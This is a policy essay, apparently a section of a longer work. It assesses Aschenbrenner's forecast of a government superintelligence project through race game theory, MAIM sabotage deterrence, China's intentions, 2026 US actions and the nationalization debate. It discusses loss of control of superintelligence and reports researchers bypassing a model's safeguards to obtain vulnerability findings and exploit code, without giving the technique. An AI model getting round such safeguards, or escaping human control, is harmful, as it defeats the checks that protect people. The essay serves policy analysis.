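A government could accept that racing is dangerous and still race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, Washington expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if Washington doesn't. Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build superintelligence in this case, but would hold back if it could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

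The table below shows when mutual restraint could last. The first number in each cell is the US payoff and the second is China's. X is a country's payoff if it races while the other holds back.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, X |
| **US races** | X, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let X be what a country gets if it races while the other holds back. If X is 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would get 10 if they held back. Katzke and Futerman in effect set X at 2, which produces a trust dilemma. Each country then does best by holding back if the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to race.

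The amount of trust required depends on X. When X is 2, holding back is the better bet if the other country is more than about 11 percent likely to hold back too. When X is 9, that threshold rises to 50 percent. These payoffs are invented, but they show why imperfect inspections could support an agreement when X is low but not when it is high. People will choose a high X if they expect the winner of a race to gain lasting dominance at little risk, and a low X if they think even a lone racer would probably face war or lose control of its own system.

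Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explore this choice with a more detailed model in which two countries each either pause or race. Drawing on surveys of researchers, they set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. They vary the harm from losing control, the winner's advantage, the gap between the countries and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If losing control is harmful enough, both countries pause. If the harm is smaller and the countries are nearly level, both race. Between these extremes are a trust dilemma and a case in which the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it. The last case closely resembles what Aschenbrenner fears from China.

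Pausing is more attractive when the winner would gain a smaller advantage and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues say the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they expect it to grow as governments take loss of control more seriously.

Trust would also require a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman argue that satellites and other intelligence could spot the data centers a superintelligence project needs, which weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about secret breakouts. But a cheater might not have to build anything new if it could redirect chips already serving ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make detection harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely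 available hardware, so a treaty might only delay its development.

They place more hope in sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of controlling it, even without a treaty.

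### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes another approach. It predicts that any great power will threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build a system that could dominate it, first with measures such as cyberattacks and, if those fail, with physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the approach later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

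They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. That doctrine threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would disable a dangerous project before it succeeded. The main trigger would be AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. To keep the threats under control, governments would discuss their limits in advance, escalate in steps and let rivals inspect their data centers.

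The Project conflicts with this approach in almost every respect. Aschenbrenner wants a guarded, secret site that no foreign power can penetrate, while Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting data centers in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. An openly declared project would therefore give China a motive to attack, and putting the work in one place would make it easier to target.

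Critics doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that it lacks a red line as clear as a nuclear attack. AI improves gradually, so a country could keep edging forward without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that the proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Abecassis worries that the final stage of AI development could take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Several RAND researchers add that a country loses its program whether it gives it up or is attacked, so it may as well keep going.

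Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the final stage at months or years, and that deterrence can work without exact limits. They point out that the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. They also argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply, and it applies to The Project too. It is a weaker answer to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, which warns that if AI projects learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain.

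Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the theory. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence, and about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. They are one analyst's judgments, but someone who accepts them could doubt that MAIM would work and still take the risk of sabotage seriously.

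### Is China racing?

American restraint would achieve much less if China were going to race anyway. Aschenbrenner expected rising AI revenues and the automation of software engineering to alert Beijing as well as Washington. Roussel and colleagues report a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute cited Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment. Wu's plan shows that a major Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not that the country's leaders share that goal.

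Weak security also supports part of Aschenbrenner's case. If China can copy the best American models, the United States has no lead to use, however fast or cautious it is. This is a strong reason to protect the labs, but as Hanania's advice shows, the government could help protect them without declaring a national race.

By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign in China's public statements or behavior that it was trying to reach superintelligence first. They noted that neither China nor the United States had imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cited the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organizations linked to the United States have created almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. China's public behavior cannot rule out a secret program, but it is little evidence of the full-scale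 effort that Aschenbrenner told his readers to assume.

Beijing would not necessarily welcome a slowdown. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that it has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) recounts that the month before, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower progress and for coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. In 2024 Amodei had wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a position Katzke and Futerman criticized alongside Aschenbrenner's. Chinese officials who remember that may well be suspicious of his newer proposal.

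China's models still seem to be behind. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up. His remark doesn't show how far ahead the US is. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney thought the two countries were probably only months apart, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. If that is still true, a six-month safety pause could use up most or all of the American lead, even if The Project did nothing to speed China up.

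## How events since 2024 compare with the prediction

By early December 2026, the US government had intervened in the leading AI labs several times, once with an order that took two models off the market, but it had not begun anything like The Project. Events can show whether and how forcefully the state intervenes, but not whether a full government project would be safe.

### The forecasts and their deadlines

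Aschenbrenner expected The Project to get under way between late 2026 and 2028, so most of his political forecasts are not yet due.

| Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington becomes alarmed about AI | 2026–2027 | Happened, mainly over hacking |
| Officials seriously debate an "AGI Manhattan Project" | 2026–2027 | Not yet due; an advisory commission proposed one in 2024 |
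| The leading labs merge | Late 2026–2028 | Not yet due; they remain separate |
| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars | Late 2026–2028 | Not yet due; companies are paying for the data centers |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026–2028 | Not yet due; no sign of it |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | Alongside The Project | Not yet due; no such coalition exists |
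| AI data centers stay out of dictatorships | None (he demanded this but did not predict it) | Not happened |

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essay with events up to May 21, 2026. He found that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while the political ones were mostly unfulfilled or reversed. When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was about 60 percent, and he expected the next generation or two of models to master it. By May 2026 a Google model had scored 94.3 percent. Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from letting models reason at length, months before OpenAI released the first model built to do so.

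Dubach concludes that dated forecasts work well for steady trends, such as computing power, and badly for anything that depends on elections and alliances. That may be right, but the comparison is uneven. Many of the technical forecasts could come true early, but none of the main political ones had reached its deadline, so Dubach calls his verdict on the political forecasts provisional. He also counts the absence of full nationalization against Aschenbrenner, who thought state ownership was possible but not the most likely form for the project. Dubach's cut-off date also fell three weeks before the government's most forceful move against a lab.

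The forecast is also hard to test before 2028 because Aschenbrenner expected officials to act late and suddenly. Little government movement toward a project in 2025 is therefore as consistent with his account as with his critics'.

### What the government has done

The first step came later in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, as Harris and Harris note. Congress did not fund one. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which, according to Dubach, used explicit Manhattan Project language. But it directed the Energy Department's own laboratories to speed up science with AI and left the companies as they were. Both episodes show that the comparison appeals to people in Washington, but neither was a decision to act on it.

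The US government began coordinating more closely with the labs in 2026 because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Aschenbrenner had written that demonstrations of AI's abilities, such as hacking critical systems, might frighten officials into action.

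*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House was about to sign an executive order on such models in late May, and had invited AI executives, when it abruptly postponed the order. Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA uses classified tests to help decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

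The Washington Examiner reported that in October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name resembles Aschenbrenner's language, but a task force can coordinate agencies without directing any company's research.

**The dispute with the Pentagon.** The government turned to coercion in February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or he would invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that the threat's legality depended on exactly what the government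 was demanding, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. The Biden administration had already used the act in 2023 to make AI developers report safety tests and large computing clusters.

The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

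The two rulings concern how far the government may punish a lab for setting conditions, and neither settles whether it may take one over. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer has that ability, so the same reasoning could apply to other labs.

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for cyber defense. On June 12, the US government sent the company a letter ordering it, under export-control law, to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users'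 nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, though it adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

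The government lifted the controls on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the conditions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. On the day the controls ended, the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

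This episode is the best test so far of Aschenbrenner's prediction. It supports his view that a frightened government can act within hours, under existing laws and despite having announced a voluntary scheme ten days earlier. But instead of taking over, the government settled after 18 days for a better filter and closer cooperation. None of the reported conditions required Anthropic to merge with a rival, move its researchers or hand over its model weights. The outcome might have been different if the failure had been more dangerous.

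Requests from officials have presumably carried more weight since June, but labs do not always comply in full. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, after their models found weaknesses in it, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

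**Ownership.** The government owns none of the leading labs. In early June, Trump showed interest in taking public stakes in them, according to The Cairo Review, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. The Cairo Review also argues that "soft nationalization" is already under way, in which labs stay private but increasingly operate like regulated strategic infrastructure.

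The US government has gained influence over when models are released and who may use them, but it does not decide what the labs build or how many labs there are. The Project would require it to decide both.

### Signs that officials do not share his view

Aschenbrenner wanted the largest computing clusters in the United States or close democratic allies. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he warned that Middle Eastern rulers might steal AI model weights stored in their countries, seize the data centers, or threaten to do either to gain leverage. Yet in November 2025 the Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, Dubach reports. Stargate UAE, a data center under construction in the Emirates, is planned to use 5 gigawatts eventually. The region has since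 proved dangerous for another reason, as Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain during the 2026 war, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026).

The government also relaxed its controls on chip exports to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China chips comparable to its H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue, and the next month officials stopped refusing export licenses for them by default. A government convinced that computing power would soon decide wars would be unlikely to sell it to its main rival. Six months later the administration cut off all foreigners' access to Fable 5. These decisions suggest that it feared what a finished model could do to computer networks more than it feared losing a race to superintelligence.

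Trump's words are weaker evidence. Bloomberg reported that on November 19, 2026, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Aschenbrenner also thinks regulation is the wrong tool for the intelligence explosion, and a president could reject regulation and still launch a government project.

Washington has so far had little financial reason to step in. Aschenbrenner expected Congress would have to be involved partly because the investment would run into trillions of dollars. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, say America's biggest technology companies spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in a single year, or about 2 percent of GDP. The Manhattan and Apollo programs each peaked at 0.4 percent, by Aschenbrenner's figures. Private investors are therefore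 financing an effort about five times as large, relative to the economy, without an appropriation from Congress.

### Why a project might never come

Some critics accept nearly everything Aschenbrenner says about AI's military importance but deny that it requires a government project. They compare AI to electricity. Every tank and missile factory needs electricity, and a country without it would lose any modern war, but no government ran a Manhattan Project to develop it. Private companies did most of the work, and armies bought from them. Much the same is true of steel and computing.

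Governments could stay customers because they only had to keep the last few steps of weapons production secret. Building a stealth bomber takes electricity, which anyone can buy, but it also takes the blueprints and engineers who understand them. On this view, an AI model is a raw input that becomes a weapon only when the military combines it with its own secret data and tools. Aschenbrenner's account of "unhobbling" partly supports this, since he too says that models need a lot of added equipment before they do useful work. Nuclear weapons would then be a poor guide to AI because they are so unusual among military technologies.

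The argument fails if a model is dangerous as it comes from the lab. Mythos 5 is a partial counterexample. Anthropic says it can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and it needs no secret military equipment. Still, the government dealt with that danger by controlling who could use the model, and the NSA reportedly used an earlier version that a private company had built. Neither step required the government to run a lab. Aschenbrenner's forecast is about systems that could design new weapons by themselves, which would be a harder case.

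### The nationalization debate

Several writers called for public ownership of AI labs in 2026, for very different reasons from Aschenbrenner's. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI for humanity's benefit because they distrusted large corporations, and argue that market incentives then captured them too. Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the labs if investors lose faith in them, and to align their models with democratic values instead of profit. They cite America's history of fostering space and telecommunications technology for the public good.

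The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to nationalize the AI companies without waiting for the markets. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs while people's jobs and freedom are at stake. Readers took this as a call to rescue the companies, and he replied three days later with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare" and wants the American left to aim for expropriation.

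Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both compare AI to weapons of mass destruction and want the state to control the AI companies. Aschenbrenner would give the security agencies control of superintelligence, while Ackerman objects that the AI industry is already embedding itself in those agencies. A takeover that met Ackerman's objection would therefore need some other public body to run the labs. Otherwise, it would carry the same risk of a coup from inside the state as The Project.

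The free-market R Street Institute argues the opposite case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms deserve support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses are acceptable. The institute thinks administrative proceedings and political influence would then replace the market that made American technology companies world leaders. This is a serious objection to government ownership of an ordinary industry, but it is less persuasive to someone who believes that superintelligence will be a weapon, because few people want a competitive market in weapons. The objection also applies in part to the June executive order, under which officials help choose who gets early access to a model.

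A direct government takeover of the labs would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property, antitrust law and the Constitution that are unlikely to be resolved quickly, according to The Cairo Review. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, thinks these obstacles matter less than they seem, since a government that considers the stakes high enough can rewrite the law. jhallard, who has worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, worries more about what would happen after a takeover, because the labs are "fickle and temperamental beasts" and the Defense Production Act was not designed for anything like them.

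The Cairo Review describes the same difficulty in China. Beijing has far more power over its companies than Washington does, but a lab that lost its best researchers after a government takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. The Cairo Review therefore expects Beijing to steer its labs but leave them in private hands. The risk is at least as great in the United States, where researchers could resign if they disliked The Project's restrictions.

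### What Aschenbrenner says now

Aschenbrenner has moved his date for superintelligence from 2030 to 2028. In a letter of more than 160 pages to his investors, dated November 24, 2026, he expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). If he is right, a government that starts in 2028, the end of his original window, would have almost no time to secure the labs before superintelligence arrives. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as a sign of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged.

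He also spoke to The New Yorker that month for a profile summarized in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026). He said that 2027 would be the last year in which life still felt "a little normal", and that swarms of AI agents would give enormous leverage to the few people directing them. He recalled that Edmund Burke had predicted, nine years before Napoleon took power, that a military strongman would end the French Revolution. He fears that AI could lead to something similar. In 2024 he had cited Burke as a reason to trust established institutions with superintelligence. The Napoleon comparison is closer to his critics' worry, since Napoleon was a general who overthrew the government he served.

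Aschenbrenner's record as an investor does little to settle whether his forecasts are right, because returns depend on timing and borrowing as much as on foresight. His fund, also called Situational Awareness, lost 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026 after bets on AI stocks made with borrowed money went wrong, but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. The wider economy has not followed his forecasts so far. Lutz notes that US growth was heading for about 3 percent in 2026, against the 10 percent or more that Aschenbrenner has predicted.

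Aschenbrenner now has a large financial interest in Anthropic, one of the companies that The Project would absorb. He kept an early stake in the company, which went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and his wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Government contracts would probably raise the value of his stake, another order like the one in June could lower it, and confiscation on Ackerman's terms would eliminate it.
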